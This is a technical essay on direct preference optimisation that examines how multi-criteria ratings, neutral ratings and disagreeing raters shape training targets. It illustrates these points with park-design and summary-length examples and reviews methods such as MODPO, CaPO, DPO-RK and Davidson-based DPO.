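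Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* that conflict does more damage, because it trains the model to do worse on a criterion. If the winning image is prettier but matches the prompt less well, DPO raises the probability of the whole image, including the mismatch. This is true of the single pair, but I don't think it is always a fault. A rater who knowingly accepts a worse match for a prettier picture has shown how she weighs the two criteria, and DPO should learn from that. It is a problem when developers want to control each criterion separately, or when the overall label came from a vote and implies a trade-off that nobody would endorse.

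### When a weighted sum is enough

An obvious way to keep the strength of preferences is to score each output on every criterion and add up the scores with fixed weights:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

Combining the ratings into one label is adequate when the scores have comparable units, everyone who will use the model trades the criteria off at the same constant rate, and a gain on one criterion can make up for any loss on another. A company that wants accurate, short summaries, and has decided how much accuracy it will give up for a shorter text, may need only the single label.

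Units are the easiest of these conditions to get wrong. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an aesthetic score from 1 to 10 and a prompt-matching score from 0 to 1. Images from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open image generator, averaged 5.95 on aesthetics and 0.826 on matching. In a plain sum, an aesthetic gain of 0.2 would count for more than raising the matching score from that average to a perfect 1. Rescaling the scores solves that problem, but developers still have to choose the weights. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often do this by rule of thumb, and that the best weights may change from prompt to prompt.

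No choice of weights helps when users make different trade-offs. Take three designs for a park, and two residents who give accessibility weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with the rest on comfort:

| Design | Accessibility | Comfort | Value to resident with weight 0.8 | Value to resident with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level plaza | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Terraced garden | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
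| Garden with one ramp | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

A fixed weight on accessibility selects the plaza if it is above about 0.45 and the terraces if it is below. Averaging the residents' weights gives 0.5, which selects the plaza and gives the second resident 0.50 instead of 0.78. Mushkani and colleagues found such differences in Montreal, where some participants valued diversity above comfort. Others could hardly separate safety from comfort, so separate weights for the two are hard to interpret.

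One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that no other design dominates. All three parks are on it. A fourth park with 0.50 for accessibility and 0.40 for comfort would not be on the frontier, because the plaza matches it on comfort and scores higher on accessibility. The frontier excludes designs that nobody who cares only about these criteria has reason to choose, but it doesn't rank the rest.

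The garden with one ramp is on the frontier, but no choice of weights ranks it first. Someone who requires at least 0.5 on both criteria would choose it. A model that produced plazas and terraces equally often would average 0.60 and 0.65, higher than the garden on both criteria, but none of its images would meet that person's requirement.

Ranking designs by their worst criterion would select the compromise, but preference pairs don't provide enough information to do this. They determine only differences between rewards, so the zero point on each criterion's scale is arbitrary, and scores on different criteria can't be compared to find the worst. Shirali and colleagues prove that for groups of people, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of individual rewards, possibly with a constant added, ranks outputs the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. The same reasoning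 applies to criteria. Setting a minimum standard therefore requires asking raters a different kind of question, such as whether a wheelchair user could reach the benches.

### One model for each set of weights

If no single set of weights suits everyone, developers can train several models and let people choose. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted DPO to do this and called the result multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO).

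Take a chatbot that should be both helpful and harmless, with separate preference pairs for each criterion. Developers begin by training an ordinary reward model on the harmlessness pairs. They then choose a weight $w$ for helpfulness, which leaves $1-w$ for harmlessness. The policy they want maximises the weighted sum of the two rewards, minus DPO's usual penalty for departing from the reference model. For that policy, the implicit reward $s(y)$ equals the weighted sum, up to a constant for each prompt. Solving for the helpfulness reward gives

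$$r_{\text{help}}(x,y)=\frac{s(y)-(1-w)\,r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y)}{w}+\text{constant}$$

The helpfulness labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with this reward, so the constant cancels as it does in DPO. The loss on the helpfulness pairs becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d-(1-w)\,\Delta r_{\text{harmless}}}{w}\right)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the reward margin, and $\Delta r_{\text{harmless}}$ is the harmlessness score of the more helpful answer minus the other answer's. Zhou and colleagues call the subtracted term, divided by $w$, the margin. Unlike $d$, this margin stays fixed while the policy trains. With more than two criteria, it becomes a weighted sum over every criterion except the one whose preference pairs are in use.

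Suppose three quarters of raters find one answer more helpful, but its harmlessness score is 2 points lower. The loss is lowest at

$$d^*=w\log 3-2(1-w)$$

At a weight of $w=0.8$, the ideal margin is 0.48, so training shifts the odds towards the more helpful answer. At $w=0.5$ the margin is −0.45, and training with the same helpfulness label shifts the odds towards the safer answer. The direction changes at a weight of about 0.65.

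It would be simpler to train on both sets of pairs at once and multiply each set's DPO loss by its weight. That averages vote shares where MODPO averages rewards, and the difference matters when one criterion is lopsided. If the answer's harmlessness score were 5 points lower, harmlessness raters would choose it less than 1 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the averaged share would be about 38 per cent and the ideal margin −0.50. MODPO's would be −1.95. Mixing the losses treats a severe safety problem much like a moderate one, because a vote share can't fall below zero. (Ali and colleagues' model for toxicity and emotional awareness also came from pooled pairs.)

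In their 2023 experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, varying the weight between the two from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In a controlled version, two existing reward models supplied the labels and also graded the finished chatbots. MODPO produced a range of models at least as good as those from reinforcement learning with weighted rewards, and better than those from mixing the losses or from averaging the parameters of two separately trained models. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a chatbot can score well on it by refusing to answer.

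MODPO's clearest advantage was that it used less GPU time, 4.0 hours per model against 13.8 for reinforcement learning. On a second task, answering questions from encyclopaedia text, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0 hours. That task also showed that only one criterion needs preference pairs, because MODPO combined people's overall preferences with scores for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness.

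No people compared the finished models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the chatbots trained on real human labels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and that real preferences may not add up linearly. Nearly all their experiments had two criteria, for which six models cover the weights in steps of 0.2. Covering the six Montreal criteria in the same steps would take 252 models.

### Several criteria in image generators

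Three methods from 2025 use DPO, or something close to it, to train image generators on several criteria. BalancedDPO and the method from Lee and colleagues take their training labels from automatic scorers, so their win rates mostly measure how well the images do on automatic scoring.

Lee and colleagues' method, calibrated preference optimisation (CaPO), addresses the problem of scores in different units. For each of 100,000 prompts, the generator produced 16 images, and three scorers rated them for general appeal, match to the prompt and aesthetics. CaPO replaces each raw score with the image's expected win rate against the other 15, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is a Borda count with a scorer in place of the raters.

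CaPO then draws the preferred image from the Pareto frontier and the rejected image from the opposite edge, the images that dominate no others. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CaPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta\bar{R}-d)^2\right]$$

where $\Delta\bar{R}$ is the difference between the two images' win rates, averaged over the scorers. The policy aims for a larger margin when the difference is larger, so strength survives. Fixed weights survive too, since the average gives each scorer exactly one third. Nor does the frontier remove conflict from the pairs. If the three scores were unrelated, six or seven of the 16 images would be on the frontier, and a preferred image could easily be uglier than the rejected one.

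Ordinary DPO trained only on aesthetic scores beat the original SDXL 82 per cent of the time on aesthetics but only 46 per cent of the time on matching the prompt. CaPO with all three scorers won 79 per cent on aesthetics, 55 per cent on matching the prompt and 61 per cent on general appeal. Most of this did not depend on using the frontier to choose pairs. When the researchers chose pairs by the plain sum of the win rates instead, CaPO still won 75 per cent on aesthetics and the same 61 per cent on general appeal.

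CaPO's advantage was smaller when people judged the images. In a study with 200 prompts and five raters per pair, its images won 54.5 per cent of votes against SDXL and 52 per cent against Diffusion-DPO, which learns from human labels. With 1,000 votes, 52 per cent is within the range of chance. Raters had to choose the "better looking" image, under instructions that described a good image as both beautiful and faithful to the text, so each vote also combined two criteria into one label.

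Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *BalancedDPO*, went back to the majority vote, this time among four automatic scorers. HPS and PickScore both predict which image people will prefer overall, CLIP measures the match to the prompt, and the fourth scores aesthetics. They concede that voting discards magnitude, but argue that it stops a scorer with large numbers from dominating and needs no weights. The table gives win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, in per cent, for models trained on different labels:

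| Source of the label | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 90 | 49 | 57 | 14 |
| CLIP alone | 11 | 58 | 59 | 63 |
| PickScore alone | 80 | 58 | 44 | 48 |
| Aesthetics alone | 52 | 27 | 56 | 58 |
| Sum of raw scores | 70 | 32 | 54 | 54 |
| Sum of rescaled scores | 84 | 43 | 60 | 62 |
| Majority vote | 85 | 78 | 64 | 69 |

Training on one scorer can worsen results on other criteria, as the 14 per cent for aesthetics in the top row shows. The majority vote's results look impressive but are hard to explain by voting. Labels from CLIP alone gave a CLIP win rate of 58 per cent, so it is strange that a vote among four scorers, including CLIP, should reach 78 per cent. The model trained on PickScore even lost to the original model on PickScore.

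Part of the explanation is that BalancedDPO also replaces the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. Without these updates, the voting model won 63, 61, 47 and 54 per cent on the four scores, compared with 71, 57, 56 and 53 for Diffusion-DPO, so it was higher on two scores and lower on two. The evaluation is also generous, because the researchers generated five images per prompt and took the best value for each score separately. A model could win on all four scores with four different images, none of them good on every criterion.

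Tamboli and colleagues argue for voting mainly because disagreeing scorers otherwise cancel out and leave training without a direction. With four scorers, a 2–2 split also cancels out in the vote, and this would happen in 37.5 per cent of pairs if the votes were coin tosses. For a 3–1 split, adding up a separate DPO loss for each scorer would hold the margin at 1.10, while voting gives the pair the same label as a unanimous one. The table can't show which is better, because the sums in it also produce one label per pair. Results on the outvoted criterion seem to have got worse on SDXL, where the voting model beat the original 98 per cent of the time on HPS but only 44 per cent of the time on aesthetics.

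Jang and colleagues keep the criteria apart within one model. Their method, multi-reward conditional DPO (MCDPO), gives every pair a vector $\gamma$ that records a win, loss or tie on each criterion, and supplies it to the model alongside the prompt. Each pair enters training twice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(d_{\gamma})+\log\sigma(-d_{-\gamma})\right]$$

Here $d_\gamma$ is the reward margin when the model receives the vector $\gamma$. Suppose image A is prettier and image B matches the prompt better. Given "win, lose", the model should favour A, and given "lose, win", it should favour B. To do both over many pairs, it has to learn which criterion each entry refers to. Jang and colleagues also set entries to "tie" at random during training, so that the model doesn't learn an easy criterion at the expense of the others.

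After training, a user can request "win, win" or strengthen just one criterion. The generator compares its predictions under the winning and losing vectors and moves the image further in the winning direction. This needs no new training, so one model can do some of what MODPO needs a range of models to do.

Jang and colleagues report that MCDPO beat earlier methods with 18 per cent of the training data on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 per cent on SDXL. When trained only on pairs with conflicting criteria, it also outperformed standard DPO trained on randomly chosen pairs. This suggests that conflicts are useful training data as long as the labels record them. But the vector records only which image is better on each criterion, so a slight loss on safety is recorded the same way as a disastrous one. Jang and colleagues offer a proof that the ideal model recovers a properly weighted reward for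 every vector. The proof relies on DPO's guarantee, which applies to labels drawn with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Here the vector already determines the winner with certainty, so I doubt that the strengths of the preferences can be recovered.

### Who sets the weights, and what no image can show

All these methods weight the criteria, whether or not anyone chose the weights deliberately. CaPO gives each of its three scorers equal weight. BalancedDPO gives each scorer one vote, but two of its four scorers predict overall preference, so overall preference counts twice. In Montreal, participants reduced 634 ideas to six criteria and ranked them by importance along the way, yet the majority vote counted every rated criterion equally. MODPO makes the weights explicit, and MCDPO lets users adjust the emphasis when they generate an image. Neither provides a procedure for deciding who may set the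 weights for a model that many people share, such as one that a city uses to plan a park.

Better weights also don't help with a criterion that raters can't see. Participants in Mushkani and colleagues' study defined inclusivity partly as support for cultural and religious needs and the avoidance of exclusionary design. A picture can show a sign in three languages, but not whether guards make teenagers leave or whether the square closes during evening prayers. Participants said that symbolic or subtle elements were not always visible, and inclusivity received the fewest ratings of the six criteria.

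In a majority vote, a criterion with no clear rating drops out, so the label depends on the criteria that can be judged from the image. Automatic scorers make this problem harder to notice because they produce a number for any image. BalancedDPO even counts two equal scores as a vote for the first image. A reward model for inclusivity, which MODPO would need, might well learn to reward visible details that accompanied high ratings, such as flags or a mixed crowd. An image model trained with it would then draw more flags, even though the square in the image might still close during evening prayers.

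## What does a neutral rating mean, and can the method learn from it?

Mushkani and colleagues recorded a rating as zero whenever a resident left the slider in the middle. A resident may do this because both squares look equally inclusive, because she can't judge inclusivity from a picture, or because she has rated hundreds of pairs and wants to finish. Residents also compared images from the trained generator with images from the original one. About half of those judgements were neutral, so how to interpret that comparison depends heavily on why residents left the slider there.

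A neutral rating, which statisticians call a tie, has at least six possible causes, and they call for different treatment in training:

| Reason for the neutral rating | How to detect it | Sensible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| The rater sees no relevant difference | Ask her to name one | Leave the odds between the outputs alone |
| Both outputs are good | Ask whether each is acceptable on its own | Make both more likely |
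| Neither output is acceptable | Ask whether each is acceptable on its own | Make both less likely |
| Advantages cancel out | Ask for a rating on each criterion | Train on the separate ratings |
| The criterion is unclear | Offer a "can't tell" button and ask what she thinks the criterion means | Leave the rating out and reword the question |
| The rater is tired or in a hurry | Show the pair again on another day, with the sides swapped | Leave the rating out |

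Repeating the pair works for fatigue because a rested rater will often have a preference. It doesn't help much when advantages cancel out, since someone who is torn today may well be torn next week. A small improvement to one image can distinguish that case from real indifference. For example, adding a bench to one of two squares should make a rater prefer it if she saw no difference between them, but probably won't if she was torn between a ramp in one and shade in the other. These follow-up questions take time, but developers could ask them about a sample of the neutral ratings.

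DPO can't distinguish a pair of good outputs from a pair of bad ones. Its loss depends only on the reward margin, which is zero whether both probabilities double or both halve. Training the model to raise or lower both probabilities requires a label for each output, like the ones Malaysian participants gave when they marked every response as acceptable or not. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, an alternative to DPO, can learn from such labels because it doesn't need pairs.

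### What happens when developers drop neutral ratings

Developers often keep close pairs out of the training data. Chen, Yang and colleagues give two examples. The Llama 3 team used DPO only on pairs in which one response was clearly better. The Qwen2 team sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

Other datasets keep close pairs but give them an arbitrary winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a widely used version of UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses scored by GPT-4. Two correct answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both score 8.5, yet the dataset lists one as preferred and the other as rejected.

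Suppose ten people compare outputs A and B. Four prefer A, one prefers B and five are neutral. Dropping the neutral ratings leaves A with four votes out of five, a share of 0.8, and an ideal reward margin of $\log 4$, or 1.39. Counting each neutral rating as half a vote for each side gives A 6.5 votes out of ten, a share of 0.65, and an ideal margin of 0.62. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds must change by a factor of about a million under the first treatment and about 490 under the second.

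Which figure is better depends on why the five people were neutral. If they were tired and would otherwise have voted like the rest, dropping their ratings is right. Counting their ratings as half-votes estimates the result of a form with only two buttons, assuming the five would split evenly. But they might all lean the same way. If they all lean slightly towards A, a two-button form would give A 90 per cent of the votes and a margin of 2.20, whereas A would lose with 40 per cent if they all lean towards B.

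Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, suggest that ties don't occur at random. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent across pairs of chatbots with enough votes, but 21.1 per cent among pairs that were almost evenly matched. Dropping ties therefore removes a larger share of votes from the closest contests, and the study found that this makes winners seem easier to identify than they are. These rates are for pairs of chatbots, not pairs of answers, so they don't show why people declared ties. In some cases, both answers may have been bad.

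Dropping neutral ratings also changes how much influence each rater has. A rater who is neutral on half her pairs contributes half as many votes as one who always picks a side. Pairs that everybody rates neutral disappear altogether, so nothing in the training data discourages the policy from favouring one of the two outputs.

### Indifference and conflict have the same target

Half-votes keep the neutral ratings in the data, but they make indifference look like disagreement. Imagine that ten people are all neutral about two photographs of nearly identical benches. Another ten compare a park that has a dog run with one that has a playground in the same spot, and five firmly prefer each. Both groups give a share of 0.5, and the average loss per rater is the same in both cases:

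$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$$

Since the whole curve is identical, and not just its lowest point at $d=0$, every training step is identical too.

A margin of zero leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, which hardly matters for the benches but matters a great deal for the parks. If the reference model draws the playground 20 times as often as the dog run, half of the raters will rarely see what they asked for, even though the vote was tied. Publishing the number of neutral ratings beside the vote would make the difference clear, because the bench raters cast no decisive votes and the park raters cast ten.

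### Two models with room for ties

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with two older statistical models that treat a tie as a third outcome. DPO's formula for the implicit reward doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model, so they only had to change how reward margins map to labels.

In Rao and Kupper's model, a rater perceives the margin $d$ between two outputs plus some random error, and picks a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold $\alpha$. If the error follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, then

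$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(y_2\succ y_1)=\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The rest of the probability belongs to the tie. Subtracting both terms from one and writing $\nu_{RK}=e^{\alpha}$ gives

$$P(\text{tie})=(\nu_{RK}^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

With a threshold of zero, ties vanish and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts instead from the requirement that allowing ties should not change the odds between the two outputs. Those odds are $e^d$ in the Bradley-Terry model, and Davidson kept them. (Rao and Kupper's model doesn't.) He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. A win for the first output, a tie and a win for the second then have the relative weights

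$$1\;:\;2\nu_D\,e^{-d/2}\;:\;e^{-d}$$

Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities. With the tie parameter $\nu_D$ set to 1, the weights at a margin of 0 are 1, 2 and 1. At a margin of 2 they are 1, 0.736 and 0.135. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good outputs tie half the time, which means $\nu_D=1$ in Davidson's model and $\nu_{RK}=3$ in Rao and Kupper's. The table compares the three models at these values, in per cent:

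| Model | Reward margin | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0 | 50.0 | none | 50.0 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Davidson | 0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 2 | 88.1 | none | 11.9 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2 | 71.1 | 24.6 | 4.3 |
| Davidson | 2 | 53.4 | 39.3 | 7.2 |

To turn either model into a training loss, Chen and colleagues take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed outcome, as DPO does. The Rao-Kupper version, DPO-RK, has one loss for wins and another for ties:

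$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}}&=-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}&=-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-d-\alpha)-\log(\nu_{RK}^2-1)\end{aligned}$$

In the Davidson version, DPO-D, the two losses are

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}}&=\log\big(1+e^{-d}+2\nu_D e^{-d/2}\big)\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}&=\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}}+\tfrac{d}{2}-\log(2\nu_D)\end{aligned}$$

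In DPO-RK, a tie has the same effect as one full vote for each output, because its loss is the sum of the two win losses minus a constant. In DPO-D, a tie counts as half a vote for each. In both methods, the opposing votes cancel when the margin $d$ is zero and otherwise pull it back towards zero. At a margin of 2, this pull has a strength of 0.67 in DPO-RK and 0.23 in DPO-D. For comparison, an ordinary DPO label has a strength of 0.5 at a margin of zero. Ordinary DPO has no label for ties, so, as Guo and colleagues point out, it pushes a tied pair apart even when the margin is already zero.

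The ten raters from the earlier example show how much the choice of model matters:

| Treatment of the five neutral ratings | Ideal reward margin | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.39 | 1,050,000-fold |
| DPO-D, $\nu_D=1$ | 1.24 | 238,000-fold |
| DPO-RK, $\nu_{RK}=3$ | 0.78 | 2,500-fold |
| Half-votes in ordinary DPO | 0.62 | 490-fold |

DPO-D gives nearly the same result as dropping the neutral ratings, because Davidson's model keeps the four-to-one odds between the outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that if raters follow this model exactly, the ideal margin depends only on the odds of one output winning rather than the other. Dropping ties would then do no harm on a pair with many ratings. It could still do harm on a pair with a single rating, because a tie label keeps the margin from growing without limit.

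Neither version solves the problem of the benches and the dog run, because with a fixed tie parameter the target margin is zero both for ten neutral ratings and for five votes each way. In DPO-D, the training steps are also identical. Both models fit an even split badly if it contains no ties, so estimating a separate tie parameter for each kind of prompt could reveal the conflict, but Chen and colleagues used one fixed value throughout.

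### What happened in translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to use tied pairs in DPO. Their largest translation experiment was from Chinese to English. They ranked 32 candidate translations of each sentence by their scores on BLEURT, an automatic measure. The best and worst formed a clear pair, as in their test of reward margins, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Ordinary DPO needs a winner, so for tied pairs they labelled the translation with the slightly higher score as preferred.

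The existing pairs of forum-post summaries contained no ties, so the researchers trained a model on all of them with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest reward margin for each prompt as a tie. To test this choice, they swapped the winner and the loser in every tied pair and trained with ordinary DPO again. The win rate against human-written summaries was 60.9 per cent with the swapped labels and 58.6 per cent with the original ones, so the labels on these pairs carried little information.

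The table shows each method's best result over the values of $\beta$ the researchers tried. The figure in brackets is the KL divergence from the reference model. Before preference training, the scores were 61.6 for translation and 37.5 per cent for summaries.

| Training | Chinese-English BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 71.5% (57) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18) | 69.5% (71) |
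| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (12) | 68.0% (12) |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (15) | 71.5% (54) |

(The translation column leaves out one DPO run that reached 67.7 with repetitive translations three times as long as the human ones.)

Adding ties made ordinary DPO slightly worse, which helps to explain why developers discard them. DPO-RK and DPO-D matched the best translation score while staying much closer to the reference model. The summarisation results are less certain, because another model judged only 256 summaries per run and a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. At a similar distance from the reference model, DPO-RK won 68.0 per cent of comparisons and DPO-D won 67.6 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for DPO trained on clear pairs.

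In a smaller experiment on translation from French, with about 800 pairs of each kind, adding ties hardly affected ordinary DPO, whose best BLEURT score went from 76.5 to 76.4. DPO-RK reached 76.6, but its translations at that setting were 20 per cent longer than the human ones and shared fewer words and phrases with them. Raising $\beta$ further made them up to 57 per cent longer than the human ones, even though the model stayed close to the reference model. Chen and colleagues argue that training on ties protects against this kind of inflated score. That may be true for Chinese, but their French results for DPO-RK contradict it.

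They also tested whether the trained models could tell ties from clear preferences, using 3,980 new pairs of each kind. Under the Rao-Kupper model, a tie is the most probable outcome when the margin is smaller than about 0.85 in either direction. At $\beta=0.1$, classification accuracy rose from 60.1 per cent for DPO trained only on clear pairs to 73.1 per cent for DPO-RK. Calling every pair a tie would have scored 50 per cent. Ordinary DPO trained on both clear and tied pairs reached 67.0 per cent, so roughly half of the improvement came from the extra data and half from the new loss. DPO-RK recognised 71.7 per cent of the ties, up from 33.1, but only 74.5 per cent of the clear pairs, down from 87.1.

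The best evidence against discarding ties is that a model trained without them still strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations. After DPO training on clear pairs alone, the margins on tied pairs averaged only 0.7, because the model sometimes favoured the first translation and sometimes the second, but their standard deviation was 13.2. With DPO-RK, the standard deviation was 1.3.

The researchers did not report DPO-RK trained only on clear pairs, which would be a useful comparison because the threshold $\alpha$ changes training even without ties. It initially gives every win a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and it keeps widening the margin after ordinary DPO has slowed down.

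Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that this matters. Their method, also called TODO, uses the same Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 0.5, so equal outputs tie about a quarter of the time. They trained two language models on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0 to 30 per cent were ties, meaning GPT-4 gave both responses the same score. They report that TODO predicted preferences better than DPO even when the training data contained no ties, so part of the benefit seems to come from the threshold alone. Their main test set contained only pairs with a clear winner, so it can't show whether TODO got better at recognising ties.

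### Ties that people declare

All the tied training pairs in these experiments came from automatic scores or a model's own reward margins, so they cover only a narrow range of neutral judgements. Two translations with the same BLEURT score may differ in tone, which may matter to a reader. Treating equal scores as ties also groups pairs of excellent outputs with pairs of useless ones.

In Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset from 2023, people compare generated images and can declare a tie. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) puts its size at over 500,000 examples. Chen and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic, at least for images, when they wrote in September 2024 that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed, because instructions to raters usually rule ties out.

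*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) comes closest to a test with human ties. During training, its method uses the policy's current reward margin to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or uninformative, so it doesn't need raters to have a neutral option. For a pair that looks uninformative, it adds a loss of $\log(1+e^{|d|})$, which is lowest when the margin $d$ is zero. But it compares each margin with a running average, so a pair looks most like a tie when its margin equals that average, not zero.

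Cho and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that had equal scores, and used a reward model to compare PLC-DPO with DPO trained on the same data. PLC-DPO won 68.5 per cent of comparisons with the added ties and 58.3 per cent without them. But the special treatment of ties seems to contribute little on ordinary data. In a separate test with a small model, removing it lowered the average win rate from 59.0 to 57.6 per cent, whereas removing the correction for reversed labels lowered it to 51.6 per cent.

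They then used MultiPref, whose raters could declare ties, only to check the method's estimates. The average weight on "uninformative" was 0.081 for pairs with unanimous raters, 0.090 for pairs that divided them and 0.100 for pairs that most raters called a tie. The order is right, but the differences are tiny. Even where most raters saw a tie, the method put only a tenth of the weight on "uninformative", so a policy's margin is evidently a poor substitute for asking raters whether they see a tie.

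In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) leave ties out of the loss but still train on the tied outputs. If A and B tie and both beat C, their method trains on A against C and B against C, but not on A against B. DPO-RK would also pull the margin between A and B towards zero. Leaving out the tie is more cautious if the rater was tired or didn't understand the criterion, but it discards her judgement if she really found A and B equally good. Liu and colleagues tested their method on reasoning and programming tasks, from which we can learn little about how people judge a public square.

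A short search for work since 2025 found no experiment that trained a DPO variant on ties declared by people, for text or images. The search did not cover separate reward models. Both DPO-RK and DPO-D can mathematically be applied to images, because they need only a reward margin and Diffusion-DPO supplies one.

Developers could also use human ties to estimate the tie parameter. Chen and colleagues instead assumed a value at which equally good outputs tie half the time. In Chatbot Arena, people declared ties in only about a fifth of votes between closely matched chatbots, while the Montreal residents were neutral about half the time across all pairs. A parameter that suits one rating form and one group of raters may therefore be badly wrong for another.

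## When raters want different things, whose preferences win?

Even when every rater has a clear preference and reports it without error, DPO has to fit conflicting preferences into one set of implicit rewards. Shirali and colleagues treat the average reward as the natural goal for a shared model, because any other weighting would count some people more than others. DPO averages votes instead, which can favour a different output.

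In one of their examples, raters compare two answers, which we can think of as a plain answer and a joke. Nine raters in ten prefer the joke and give it a reward of 1, against 0.5 for the plain answer. The tenth finds the joke offensive and gives it −10. The joke's average reward is therefore −0.1, which is 0.6 lower than the plain answer's. A single Bradley-Terry rater with these average rewards would choose the joke 35 per cent of the time. The actual raters choose it 56 per cent of the time, because nine in ten choose it with probability 0.62 and the tenth almost never does.

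If $\Delta_u$ is the difference between the two rewards for a rater of type $u$, then in general

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\;\neq\;\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u]\big)$$

DPO fits the left side, the share of votes, but maximising the average reward requires the right side. The two differ because $\sigma$ flattens out as the reward gap grows. A rater with a reward gap of 5 already picks her favourite 99.3 per cent of the time, so widening the gap to 10.5 raises that figure by less than one percentage point while more than doubling her effect on the average reward. In the example, DPO's ideal margin is 0.24 in favour of the joke, and more ratings would only make the estimate of the joke's 56 per cent vote share more precise.

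With three or more outputs, the votes may not fit any single set of rewards, as in the earlier case where half the raters were indifferent. DPO then fits a compromise between the contradictory comparisons.

### The compromise is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this compromise is for reward models, and Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO. Let $D$ be the distribution from which a dataset's outputs for a prompt come, and let $P(y\succ y')$ be the share of all raters' choices that favour $y$ over $y'$. The Borda count of an output is

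$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, DPO's implicit rewards put outputs in the same order as their Borda counts.

The proof is short. Suppose each preference pair consists of two independent draws from $D$. At the minimum of the loss, no change to the implicit reward of a single output can lower the loss any further, so the derivative with respect to $s(y)$ is zero. This gives

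$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)\big]=B(y)$$

The left side is the share of comparisons that the policy predicts $y$ will win, and the right side is the share $y$ actually wins. The left side is the same increasing function of $s(y)$ for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward.

This order is relative to the reference model, so an output with the highest Borda count may still be rare. The theorem doesn't give the size of the implicit rewards, and Shirali and colleagues know of no general formula for it. The Borda count and the reward can rank outputs differently only when raters have different reward functions.

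### Short, medium and long summaries

Suppose three equally common rater types judge summaries of three lengths, and each length appears equally often in the data. Shirali and colleagues give the types these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

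Raters of types A and C choose a medium summary over a short one 73 per cent of the time, and type B raters do so 5 per cent of the time. The three types together choose medium over short 50.3 per cent of the time, and they choose medium over long at the same rate. Medium ranks last by average reward but first by Borda count.

Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion, although DPO hardly promotes medium summaries here. The ideal margin between medium and short is only 0.013. If the reference model writes all three lengths equally often, a perfectly trained DPO policy at $\beta=0.1$ would write medium summaries 36 per cent of the time and each of the others 32 per cent. A policy that maximised the average reward under the same penalty would write medium summaries less than 2 per cent of the time. DPO's main fault in this example is that it barely responds to two groups' strong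 preferences about length.

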